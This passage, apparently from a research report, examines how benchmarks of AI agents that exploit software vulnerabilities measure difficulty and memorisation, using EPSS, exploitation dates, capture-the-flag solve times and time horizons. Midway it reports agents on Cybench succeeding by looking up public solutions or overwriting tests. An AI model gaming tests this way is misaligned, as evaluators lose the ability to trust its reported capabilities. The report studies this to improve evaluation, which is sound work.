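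### Why a perfect forecast would not measure difficulty

Suppose a future version of EPSS predicted exploitation perfectly. It still wouldn't measure exploit difficulty, because attackers also consider what they stand to gain. If $B$ is the benefit an attacker expects from exploiting a flaw and $C$ is the cost of producing a working exploit, a simple model of the forecast is

$$P(\text{exploited}) = P(B > C)$$

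Only $C$ depends on difficulty. A low probability can mean that the exploit is hard to write or that few attackers want it.

Allodi and Massacci found signs of this trade-off in their data. Among flaws that CVSS version 2 rated Medium for complexity, 25% of those in NVD had high impact, compared with 84% of those that Symantec had seen attackers use. Among attacked flaws of Low complexity, the share was 32%. Attackers seem to have accepted extra work mainly when the reward was large.

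Flaws in exploit kits were also rated as more complex than average, with 63% at Medium compared with 30% in NVD. This is weaker evidence that attackers choose harder flaws, because CVSS version 2 had no separate User Interaction metric and analysts often chose Medium when a victim had to open a page. Exploit kits attack people who visit a web page, so much of the difference may come from how the attack reaches the victim.

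Attackers may not use an easily exploited flaw if few valuable targets run the software. Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, and Help Net Security reports that only a handful are confirmed to have been exploited. Some attacks may have gone undetected. In software for running AI models, nearly a quarter of the 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 involve an interface that requires no login or a server that attackers can trick into sending requests. Many of these are probably easy to exploit.

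Attackers also need only one way in. If a product has five flaws that are equally hard to exploit, they may write an exploit for one and ignore the other four. A study that measured difficulty by exploitation would then put that one in a different category from the rest.

Hard flaws do get exploited when the target is valuable enough, as happened with the Chrome flaw CVE-2024-0519. Google counted 90 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers used in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Nearly half were in business technology, and browser exploitation fell to historic lows. Better browser defences could explain that fall, but so could a shift towards more profitable business targets, and the count isn't enough to tell which.

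Once someone publishes an exploit, $C$ falls to almost nothing for everyone else, so even a flaw that took months to exploit may have a high EPSS value.

### Predicting whether anyone will write an exploit

Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, tried to get closer to difficulty by estimating the probability that someone will develop a functional exploit, whether or not attackers ever use it. A functional exploit is one that achieves the flaw's full security impact. Predicting development rather than use removes some of the influence of attackers' choices.

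One study collected 103,137 vulnerabilities and found evidence of functional exploits for 32,093 of them in vulnerability databases, commercial attack tools and records of real attacks. It then trained a model on the text of technical write-ups and on published proofs of concept, most of which only trigger the flaw.

Earlier researchers predicted exploits from the existence of a proof of concept, which produced many false alarms. Suciu and colleagues instead measured features of the proof of concept's code, such as its length, the number of paths through it and the functions it calls. Both a proof of concept and an exploit have to trigger the flaw, so if triggering it takes complicated code, the full exploit will probably be complicated too.

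One month after disclosure, the model's precision was 86%, compared with 49% for existing measures. Precision is the share of flaws predicted to have an exploit that really did have one. The researchers also tested three expert-based ratings:

- The exploitability part of CVSS version 3 never exceeded a precision of 19%, whatever the cutoff.
- Microsoft's Exploitability Index reached at most 45% on 1,100 flaws in Microsoft products.
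- Red Hat's severity rating also reached at most 45%, on 3,030 flaws in its products.

These ratings covered different flaws, and precision depends partly on how many flaws in each set have exploits. The percentages therefore don't show that Microsoft's experts were more than twice as accurate as CVSS.

Microsoft's experts use its Exploitability Index to tell customers how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, on a four-value scale. The index could help choose tasks from Microsoft products, but most benchmarks of real vulnerabilities use open-source software, which it doesn't cover.

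Expected exploitability is the closest of these measures to exploit difficulty, but it still depends on whether anyone wants to write the exploit. When no exploit is known, one may still exist in secret or be written later. Suciu and colleagues adjusted their model's training for this, and its performance hardly changed when they hid about 20% of the known exploits.

Some of the model's success may also come from a leak in the data. Among flaws with proof-of-concept code in Ruby, 92% had a functional exploit, because Metasploit's finished exploits are written in Ruby. The model may therefore be recognising exploits that already exist. Even when it correctly predicts that someone will write an exploit, it doesn't predict whether writing it will take a day or six months.

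### SSVC and LEV

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives defenders a decision instead of a score. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre, developed it after criticising CVSS and released the first version in 2019. In CISA's version, an analyst answers questions about four things:

- whether attackers are using the flaw or a proof of concept is public
- whether an attacker would gain partial or total control of the software
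- whether an attacker could automate the attack
- how much the organisation's work and public well-being depend on the affected system.

The answers lead to one of four recommendations, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains how to include EPSS values in the decision.

The question about automation is the most closely related to difficulty, but it concerns how easily an attacker can repeat the attack against many targets. An exploit that took months to write may be easy to automate. The recommendation also depends on the organisation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* placed none of the 13 KEV flaws in the most urgent category when it assumed a low impact on the organisation and the public, eight when it assumed a medium impact, and all 13 when it assumed a high impact.

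NIST's Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities measure (LEV), proposed in 2025, looks backwards. It combines a flaw's past EPSS values to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. In simplified form, if $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the EPSS values at the start of successive 30-day periods,

$$\text{LEV} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

A flaw with an EPSS value of 0.05 in each of 12 periods would have a LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 0.46. The calculation treats the periods as independent, which is doubtful because a flaw that attackers have ignored for 11 periods is probably less likely than usual to be exploited in the twelfth. LEV could help estimate how many exploited flaws are missing from KEV, but as a measure of difficulty it has the same limits as EPSS.

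### What a benchmark author can use

These records can help an author choose and describe tasks.

| Record | Useful for | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS value, with its version | Selecting both likely and unlikely targets of attack | A low value means the exploit is hard to write |
| KEV listing | Showing that attackers have exploited the flaw | An unlisted flaw is hard to exploit |
| Code on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit | Identifying exploits an agent could copy | A flaw without public code is hard to exploit |
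| Expected exploitability | Deciding which flaws to try to reproduce first | A probability gives the effort required |
| Microsoft's Exploitability Index | Choosing among flaws in Microsoft products | Its values are comparable with other vendors' ratings |
| SSVC answers | Recording whether a proof of concept was public | An urgent flaw is easy to exploit |
| LEV | Estimating how many past attacks KEV has missed | A low value means attackers tried and failed |

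Agents may solve more tasks with high EPSS values than with low ones even if EPSS doesn't measure difficulty, because public exploit code raises EPSS values and also gives agents something to copy. Researchers should therefore compare success rates at high and low EPSS values separately for flaws with and without public exploit code. They should also use EPSS values from before the benchmark's release, because exploits published with the benchmark could raise later values.

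Some claims that a benchmark's flaws are hard to exploit rest on the absence of attacks, which is weak evidence when the benchmark has only 40 flaws. At Google's rate of one exploited flaw in 431, the chance that a random sample of 40 would include no exploited flaws is (430/431)⁴⁰, or about 91%. Attackers would probably have exploited none of 40 easy flaws either.

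## What publication dates can show

Benchmark authors use dates to argue that a model can't have memorised an exploit, because the flaw became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. People also use dates to infer difficulty, assuming that a flaw attackers took months to exploit must have been hard. The memorisation argument can work if the evaluator picks the right date and keeps the agent off the web, but the difficulty argument is much weaker.

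### The dates of one flaw

A single vulnerability has at least six dates, which can be months apart.

| Date | What happens | What a model trained afterwards may know |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | The finder tells the vendor, usually in private | Nothing, unless the report was public |
| Patch | The developers fix the code | Where the flaw is, if the software is open source |
| CVE reserved | A CNA sets a number aside | Usually nothing |
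| CVE published | The record goes public | A short description and some links |
| NVD published | NVD copies the record and may add data later | Little more than the CVE record |
| First public exploit | Someone publishes a working attack | How to carry out the attack |

The date to compare with the cutoff depends on what the task withholds. In a zero-day setting, the evaluator should use the earliest date on which any information about the flaw became public, often the date of the patch. In a one-day setting, the exploit is the main thing a model could recall that the task doesn't already provide, so the date of the first public exploit or detailed write-up matters more. If it is unclear which date applies, the earliest public date is the safe choice.

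The CVE publication date alone can mislead in either direction. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) reports that Linux developers publish a fix in the main source code first, and that distributions often take dozens of days to adopt it. If the CVE record comes out late, a flaw can count as newer than the model's training cutoff even though the model has already seen the fix. Conversely, KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for Linux kernel exploits, often releases the exploit code only after a grace period, so a model could know the CVE but no exploit for it. The year in a CVE number is even less reliable, since it may be the year a CVE Numbering Authority reserved the number.

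Researchers date vulnerabilities in different ways. Pu and colleagues used the date of the patch. *BountyBench* (2025), which uses flaws from programmes that pay for bug reports, takes the date of public disclosure because the reports are confidential at first. *SEC-bench* (2025) uses the date the CVE was reserved. This can put a flaw in the "before" group even though nothing about it was public until after the cutoff, which would make any effect of memorisation look smaller than it is.

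### The other date in the comparison

A model can also have more than one training cutoff, or no stated cutoff at all. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code-writing models, lists the cutoffs that developers state. The pre-training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025, but its post-training data (used in later rounds of training) runs to May 2026, so an evaluator should use the later date. DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the review examined, so evaluators have to estimate one before testing their models.

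An argument from publication dates that is sound for one model can fail for the next. *AXE* tested GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of 1 October 2023, on the CVE-Bench flaws, which became public from 1 May 2024. The agents had no internet access. This is a good argument that GPT-4o had not already seen the flaws, but every cutoff in the review falls during or after the six weeks from which CVE-Bench drew them. Those cutoffs range from June 2024 to June 2026, and the most recent leave only a few months of flaws to test on.

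*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) points out that using only recent flaws excludes older techniques, which still matter because company networks often contain old protocols and services.

### A gap that memory doesn't explain

In an invented example, an evaluator has 20 flaws published before a model's cutoff and 20 published after it. The agents solve 12 of the older flaws and six of the newer ones. Once the evaluator splits the results by target, this difference no longer looks like a sign that the agents remembered the older exploits.

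| Target | Older flaws solved | Newer flaws solved |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 11 of 15 (73%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Browsers | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| All | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The agents did slightly better on the newer web flaws and slightly worse on the newer browser flaws. Most of the older flaws are in web applications, which are easier here, and most of the newer ones are in browsers. To remove the effect of the mix, the evaluator can calculate what each group's rate would be if half its flaws were of each type:

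$$\text{Older: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{11}{15} + \tfrac{1}{5}\right) = 46.7\% \qquad \text{Newer: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{2}{15}\right) = 46.7\%$$

The 30-point gap disappears, so it is not evidence of memorisation. The comparison can't rule out memorisation, though, because two of the four cells hold only five flaws each, and one more success in either would change its rate by 20 points.

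The same problem arose in KEX-bench, a benchmark presented in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Agents have to turn 40 known Linux and Windows kernel flaws into specific building blocks of an attack, such as overwriting a chosen piece of memory. Only three of the 40 flaws were newer than the cutoff of at least one model whose cutoff the researchers could determine. There were 16 pairings of an agent with a task newer than its model's cutoff, and 13 of them involved Windows tasks.

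Windows tasks were much harder than Linux tasks in this benchmark. Without a sample proof of concept, the agents succeeded in three of 220 Windows attempts and 34 of 275 Linux attempts. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have shown a drop even if memory had no effect. Jang and colleagues decided not to publish one, and more benchmark authors should do the same when they have so few recent flaws.

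### Tests for memorisation

Memorisation does happen with coding benchmarks. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, models that saw only a bug's description could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, but at most 53% in other projects.

Pu and colleagues ran the most careful test on security flaws. They gave agents the patch for each of 100 KernelCTF flaws and asked for an input that would crash the unpatched kernel. The agents had no internet access and used two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex family, which has a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024.

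| Model | 58 flaws patched before the cutoff | 42 flaws patched after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 (58.6%) | 22 (52.4%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 (48.3%) | 19 (45.2%) |

They also checked whether the two groups had a similar mix of flaws. Flaws that involve a timing race were much harder to reproduce. The better model reproduced seven of 24, compared with 49 of the other 76. These flaws made up about 24% of both groups, and the main types of memory error were evenly spread as well.

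Neither difference is statistically significant, and Pu and colleagues conclude that success doesn't depend on the cutoff. This is a little too strong, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the better model's gap runs from 13 points in favour of the newer flaws to 26 points in favour of the older ones. The test makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the agents' success, but it can't rule out a substantial contribution. It also covers only the triggering input, and a published exploit might help a model more with the later steps.

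Smaller tests show even less. *SEC-bench* compares 15 flaws from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. GPT-4o patched one more of the newer flaws than of the older ones, and Claude 3 Haiku patched one fewer, a difference of 6.7 percentage points in each case.

*PentestEval* (2025) groups flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff with undisclosed flaws and flaws that have no CVE. This is risky because a blog post or bug tracker may describe a flaw that has no CVE. An evaluator should search for such descriptions before treating a flaw as unknown to the model.

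Success on newer flaws can still be useful without a comparison to older ones. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent using GPT-4.1 tried to rediscover 142 flaws disclosed after that model's cutoff, without descriptions of them, and reproduced five (3.5%). If the cutoff is accurate and the agent couldn't look the flaws up, it didn't get those five from memory of the disclosures. But this result doesn't measure how much memory helps on older flaws.

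### How web access defeats the argument

A model's knowledge cutoff limits what it learned in training, but an agent that can search the web during the test can also read exploits published after the cutoff. Fang and colleagues gave their agent web search, so the publication dates of the vulnerabilities they tested can't rule out that it copied a published exploit.

*CTFusion* (2026) tested how a search tool affects an existing agent's score on capture-the-flag challenges, competition tasks in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. With the tool, the score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, as summarised in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). Several of the agent's answers came from public solutions, but not all of the increase is cheating. Human contestants also search for techniques and similar cases, and the scores alone don't distinguish that from copying a solution.

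The same summary reports that agents scored 14.4% on old challenges and 6.3% in live competitions, where nobody had published a solution yet. Published solutions may explain the gap, but the live challenges may simply have been harder.

Execution logs are better evidence than publication dates. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of 464 successful runs on Cybench, another set of competition challenges. Of those runs, 16 (3.4%) succeeded by searching for public solutions or overwriting tests. Even this small share could matter if it were concentrated among the hardest tasks, which often determine what people conclude about a new model.

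Evaluators should block internet access, not just tell the agent to avoid it, and then check the logs for attempts to use it. They should also look for answers inside the test environment, since a project's full version history may include the fix and its explanation. When Pu and colleagues wanted to test agents without the developers' notes on each patch, they had to forbid the agents from reading the history and then check the logs to confirm that the agents had complied.

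### Hiding, changing and inventing flaws

Because recent flaws run out quickly, some designers instead try to make the model's memory less useful. In AgentXploit-Bench, the benchmark in *AgentXploit*, the agent has to find and exploit 72 published flaws in AI agent software. In the main test, the designers withhold the CVE number, the description, the name of the vulnerable function, any discussion of the patch and the exact condition for success. This keeps the agent from looking up an answer by name, but the agent can still recognise a well-known project and remember what was wrong with it.

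The designers therefore changed the code for 20 of the tasks. They renamed functions and variables, deleted comments and moved the relevant file, while keeping the flaw and the program's behaviour the same. Across three runs, the agent identified the path to the flaw in 43 of 60 attempts on the original code and 41 of 60 on the altered code, so the agent doesn't seem to rely much on familiar names. However, the test covers only the search for the flaw, and a model that remembers the underlying mistake could still recognise it. The designers don't claim the benchmark is free of contamination.

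KEX-bench changes the goal instead of the code, with the grader picking a new random value or memory address on every run, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a stored answer. When Jang and colleagues replayed old successful attacks against new targets, the grader rejected all six attempts. An agent can still learn from a remembered exploit where to begin and which method works.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding new vulnerabilities to real open-source projects. It has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones. Agents could connect only to their model's own service, and the grader rejects the project's published fix for its old, real flaw. The benchmark measures whether agents can find and repair flaws, not exploit them, but designers of exploit benchmarks could use the same method.

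The 11 agents' scores on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points in either direction. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, and the average advantage for the public tasks was only about 0.7 points. These similar scores show that the two sets are about equally hard, so if later models do much better on the public tasks, memorisation will be the likely reason. The scores don't show that these 11 agents had memorised nothing, since the public tasks were new as well.

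Held-out tasks can leak too, for instance if a model's developer trains on data from evaluation runs. Inserted flaws have no history of real attacks and may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so designers should test them on people or several agents before calling them realistic.

### VulnCheck's exploitation times

Claims about difficulty also use dates. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck first recorded evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. For 23.43% of the vulnerabilities, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, down from 28.93% in 2025.

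It would be easy to conclude that exploits have become a third easier to write. The full distribution doesn't support this.

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
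| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws exploited within 31 days barely rose, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell mainly because a smaller share of the flaws were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation appeared. This could happen even if attackers work no faster. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, so attackers had more recently published flaws to choose from.

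The share exploited by publication day shows no steady trend either. It was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), then rose in 2025 and fell back.

All these figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited. Half of those are exploited within 80 days of disclosure, but *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) mistakenly applies this figure to all flaws. VulnCheck recorded only about 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 CVEs published in the period.

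### Why the interval doesn't measure effort

The time between publication and known exploitation has several parts:

$$T = S + W + U + D$$

$S$ is the time from publication until an attacker starts work, $W$ is the time spent writing the exploit, $U$ is the wait before using it, and $D$ is the delay before someone detects and reports the attack. Only $W$ relates to difficulty, and it is measured in calendar days, not hours of work.

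$S$ is negative if the attacker knew about the flaw before publication. An attacker who starts 60 days early and needs all 60 to write the exploit can use it on publication day, so $T$ is zero. Another may ignore a flaw for 75 days after publication, write the exploit in one day and get caught four days later, so $T$ is 80. Ranking these invented cases by $T$ would make the one-day exploit look harder than the 60-day one. A real example of the problem is CVE-2024-0519, the Chrome flaw that reportedly defeated specialists even though its $T$ is zero.

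$S$ and $U$ also depend on what attackers want. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 data are in content management systems, a larger share than in the past, and many of these are in WordPress plugins. A change in the mix of targets can move the median, as it created the gap in the invented example above.

$D$ depends on who is watching for attacks. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report at least one of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was first for 70, more than any other source. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited flaws in its own catalogue and 82 in CISA's KEV, whose limits the previous section describes. Because coverage differs so much, two catalogues' dates for the first recorded attack on a flaw may be weeks apart, or one catalogue may have no record of an attack.

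A short interval can still put an upper limit on how long an exploit took to write. If only a flaw's finders knew about it before disclosure and a stranger published a working exploit three days later, then somebody needed at most three days to write it. The limit applies to one person or team with unknown skills. It doesn't apply to Copy Fail, because its finders had time to prepare their exploit before telling anyone about the flaw. A long interval sets no such limit, since perhaps nobody tried to write an exploit sooner.

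### Older intervals and AI assistance

Even an accurate $W$ goes out of date. In tests by Pu and colleagues, successful runs with GPT-5.1 Codex Max got from a Linux kernel patch to a crash in 12 minutes on average. If a researcher in 2018 spent two weeks on that step by hand, an interval from that year mostly reflects work that a model can now do in minutes.

Dividing all the old intervals by the same number wouldn't correct for this, because AI doesn't speed up every step equally. Jang and colleagues found that agents often crashed a kernel but failed to turn the crash into controlled access to memory. If two flaws each have a recorded interval of a month, the one that took that long because it was hard to trigger may now be quick to exploit, while the one that took that long because of the later steps may still be slow.

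AI also makes the date of the first public exploit less reliable. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs from 2025, and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. An evaluator should run the earliest published exploit against the vulnerable version before recording its date. Anyone comparing intervals should also do so only within the same kind of software and roughly the same year, and note whether the exploit writers had AI tools.

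## Timing people and counting who succeeds

Evaluators can give people the task and time them or count how many succeed. This avoids most of the delays that make publication dates a poor measure of effort. Researchers have taken such figures from hacking competitions, a training platform and paid professionals. These figures reflect exploit difficulty more closely than anything in the public records, but they depend heavily on who took part and under what rules.

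### First solve times in Cybench

In a capture-the-flag competition, the first solve time of a challenge is the time the fastest team took to solve it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used first solve times to rate the difficulty of 40 challenges from four competitions. Two earlier benchmarks had relied on points, which organisers assign before anyone has tried the challenge. First solve times are based on what teams actually did, and teams have a reason to hurry because the first to solve a challenge earns extra points or prizes.

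The 40 first solve times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Eight models from 2024 had one attempt at each challenge, with at most 15 steps. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven (17.5%), and no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts and different tools, the limit stayed at 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved challenges with longer first solve times only when given a series of guiding questions. In one set-up, these helped it solve a challenge with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes.

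Zhang and colleagues conclude that first solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for agents, and such a clean cutoff is good evidence for that. They also say in the introduction that most attempts at challenges within the limit succeeded, but the paper's own scores don't support this. The eight models had 31 successes in total. The paper reports that 73% of the challenges within the limit were solved by at least one model, which implies that there were at least 11 such challenges. The success rate was therefore at most 31 out of 88, or 35%.

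The paper also reports scores weighted by the base-2 logarithm of the first solve time, so that slower challenges count for more. This weighting lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 8.4%, because the model solved only challenges at the easy end. The unweighted score alone doesn't show how hard the solved challenges were.

The 11-minute limit is long out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own hacking tasks, including six that it expects to take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI's May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. These tasks are not from Cybench and their times are not first solve times, but the results make it unlikely that a challenge with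 a first solve time of a few hours is too hard for the best current models. Cybench is therefore probably more useful now for comparing weaker models.

Only two of Cybench's 40 challenges are in the category for exploiting software to run code or gain privileges, which matters when citing it as evidence about exploits. Sixteen of the others are cryptography and eight are web security.

### What the fastest team's time includes

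The four competitions did not record first solve times in the same way, so Zhang and colleagues had to work some of them out.

| Competition | Challenges | Teams | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the event |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the challenge's release |
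| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement, counted from the start of the event |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Organisers' chat messages |

The HackTheBox times may be too long but not too short, because they exclude any team that failed a challenge, even if it was the fastest on another. One HKCert time depends on a guess. The organisers announced that teams had solved a challenge called MOTP 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event. A second batch of challenges had been released after four hours, and MOTP was labelled easy, so the researchers assumed it was in that batch and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the time is more than five times as long. MOTP is also the 52-minute challenge that the paper lists as the hardest GPT-4o solved with guiding questions.

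Even an exact first solve time doesn't measure how long a team worked on a challenge, because the clock also runs while the team works on other challenges. A team that spends three hours on other challenges and then solves this one in 20 minutes has a time of 3 hours and 20 minutes. With thousands of teams, somebody probably opens an easy-looking challenge straight away, so the error should be worst for challenges that look hard or are released when teams are busy. Team members may also split the work, so an hour on the clock could be four hours of labour. To correct for both problems, organisers would have to log when each team first opens a challenge and how many people work on it.

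First solve times also depend on how many teams compete. Suppose the logarithms of teams' solve times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The fastest of 100 teams would then typically take about a sixth of the median time, and the fastest of 1,000 about a ninth. Having ten times as many teams would cut the first solve time by about 40% on the same challenge. A few elite teams entering one event and skipping another could have a bigger effect. Comparing first solve times within one event is safer, as is reporting the median of the ten fastest teams along with the number that tried.

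A challenge that nobody solves has no first solve time, but dropping it removes the hardest part of the scale. A designer can safely keep it with an entry such as "more than 48 hours, 60 teams tried", provided that someone has checked that a solution exists. The Cybench team checked this for all its challenges by writing a script that solves each one.

Solve times may also include computing time. If a solution takes ten minutes of thought and a five-hour computer search for a key, the first solve time is over five hours, and a team with faster machines would make the challenge look easier. Organisers rarely know how long a team's programs ran, but a researcher running a timed study can log this and report it separately from the person's active time.

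### Pass rates in PACEbench

The share of people who solve each task can rank tasks by difficulty even when nobody has timed the attempts. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this pass rate for 15 of the 17 real web vulnerabilities in the simplest part of the benchmark. The rates range from 30.32% for CVE-2021-41773, which lets an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, to 86.54% for CVE-2022-28512, a SQL injection.

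The type of flaw doesn't determine the pass rate. CVE-2022-32991 is also a SQL injection, and its pass rate is only 50.62%. This is some of the best evidence that readers can learn little about a benchmark's difficulty from its list of flaw types.

Liu and colleagues did not run a trial; they copied the success rates on 22 September 2025 from Chunqiu Yunjing, an online platform for practising penetration testing. The paper describes the challenges as "attempted by numerous human experts", but it doesn't report how many people tried each one, how experienced they were, how long they had, or whether they could read other users' solutions. It also doesn't explain whether the rate counts people or attempts. Someone who opens a challenge, looks around and leaves might count as a failure or not be counted at all.

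Pass rates on a platform can mislead because people pick their own challenges. In an invented example, 800 beginners and 200 experts try to exploit an easy flaw, and 60% of the beginners and 95% of the experts succeed, for a pass rate of 67%. Ten beginners and 90 experts try a harder flaw, and 10% of the beginners and 70% of the experts succeed, for a pass rate of 64%. The two flaws look almost equally difficult even though both groups did far worse on the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning tasks to people at random, or at least by reporting the pass rate for each level of experience.

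Liu and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 and found that fewer of them succeeded as the human pass rate fell. Some models still exploited CVE-2022-32991 and CVE-2021-41773, which the paper calls difficult for people. That label fits CVE-2021-41773, which had the lowest human pass rate, better than CVE-2022-32991, which about half of users solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded because agents can try many inputs quickly without making careless errors. The models may also have remembered published exploits, since the flaws' CVE numbers date from 2021 to 2024.

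The comparison is rough. A flaw counted as solved if a model succeeded in any of five attempts, while users counted in the platform's solve rates may have made one attempt or fifty. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved seven of the 17 flaws. Only 15 flaws have ratings, so a couple of unusual ones can change the apparent trend. Each rated flaw was solved by at least 30% of users, so the benchmark can't show whether difficulty for people still matches difficulty for agents on flaws that most specialists can't solve.

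Pass rates among non-experts also go out of date as a guide to what agents can do. AISI commissioned a study of people below expert level, which RAND, a US research organisation, published as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). RAND's related article, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that the harder competition challenges were very difficult for both novices and technical users, and that some were out of reach for both groups even with 2025 chatbots. It argues that agents have since made such tasks accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The low pass rate among novices was therefore a poor forecast of what an agent would do a year later.

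### From working time to a time horizon

A more controlled approach is to pay skilled people to do the tasks and time them. METR, a research non-profit, bases its time horizons on these timings. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates the time people need for 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempt each task with the same instructions and automatic scoring as the models, typically about four attempts per task. METR then calculates the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts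 the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

The curve is a logistic regression. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, then

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how capable the model is, and the slope $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. Success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the formula becomes

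$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the predicted rate is 23%. A model can therefore often fail at tasks much shorter than its horizon and still solve some that are much longer.

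The same curve gives a horizon for any other level of reliability. For 80%, the log-odds must be $\ln 4$, so

$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

which is about 12 minutes in this example. One claim that the model can do hour-long tasks and another that it can do 12-minute tasks could both come from this curve. A horizon without its success rate is almost meaningless.

Estimating how long a task takes from successful attempts alone makes the hardest tasks look too easy. In another invented case, five specialists have eight hours each. Two finish, after three and five hours, and three run out of time. The geometric mean of the successes is 3.9 hours, but the median for the whole group is above eight because three of the five needed longer than that. An evaluator should record the time spent on every failed attempt and treat it as a lower limit on the time needed, as medical researchers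 do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

The straight-line relation in the formula is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in METR's data, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time still tracked difficulty well over the whole range.

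Those tasks are in software engineering, and the flat stretch may not lie in the same place for exploits. But the researchers' recommendation still applies to exploits. They suggest plotting each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for models, which would show any range where extra human time makes little difference.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) offers a partial check on the choice of curve. It fitted a different curve to results on mathematics problems, one in which success falls exponentially as human time rises, and found much the same ranking of models and horizons of a similar size. The horizons still depended on the human baseline and the type of task, so a horizon from one benchmark isn't a general property of the model.

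### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI applies the method to its "narrow cyber suite". The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example through web attacks or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each task in this analysis has an estimated expert completion time instead of a difficulty tier. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest.

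AISI measures the horizon at an 80% success rate and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task, where a token is a short piece of text. With these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The token limit keeps models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the best models can do.

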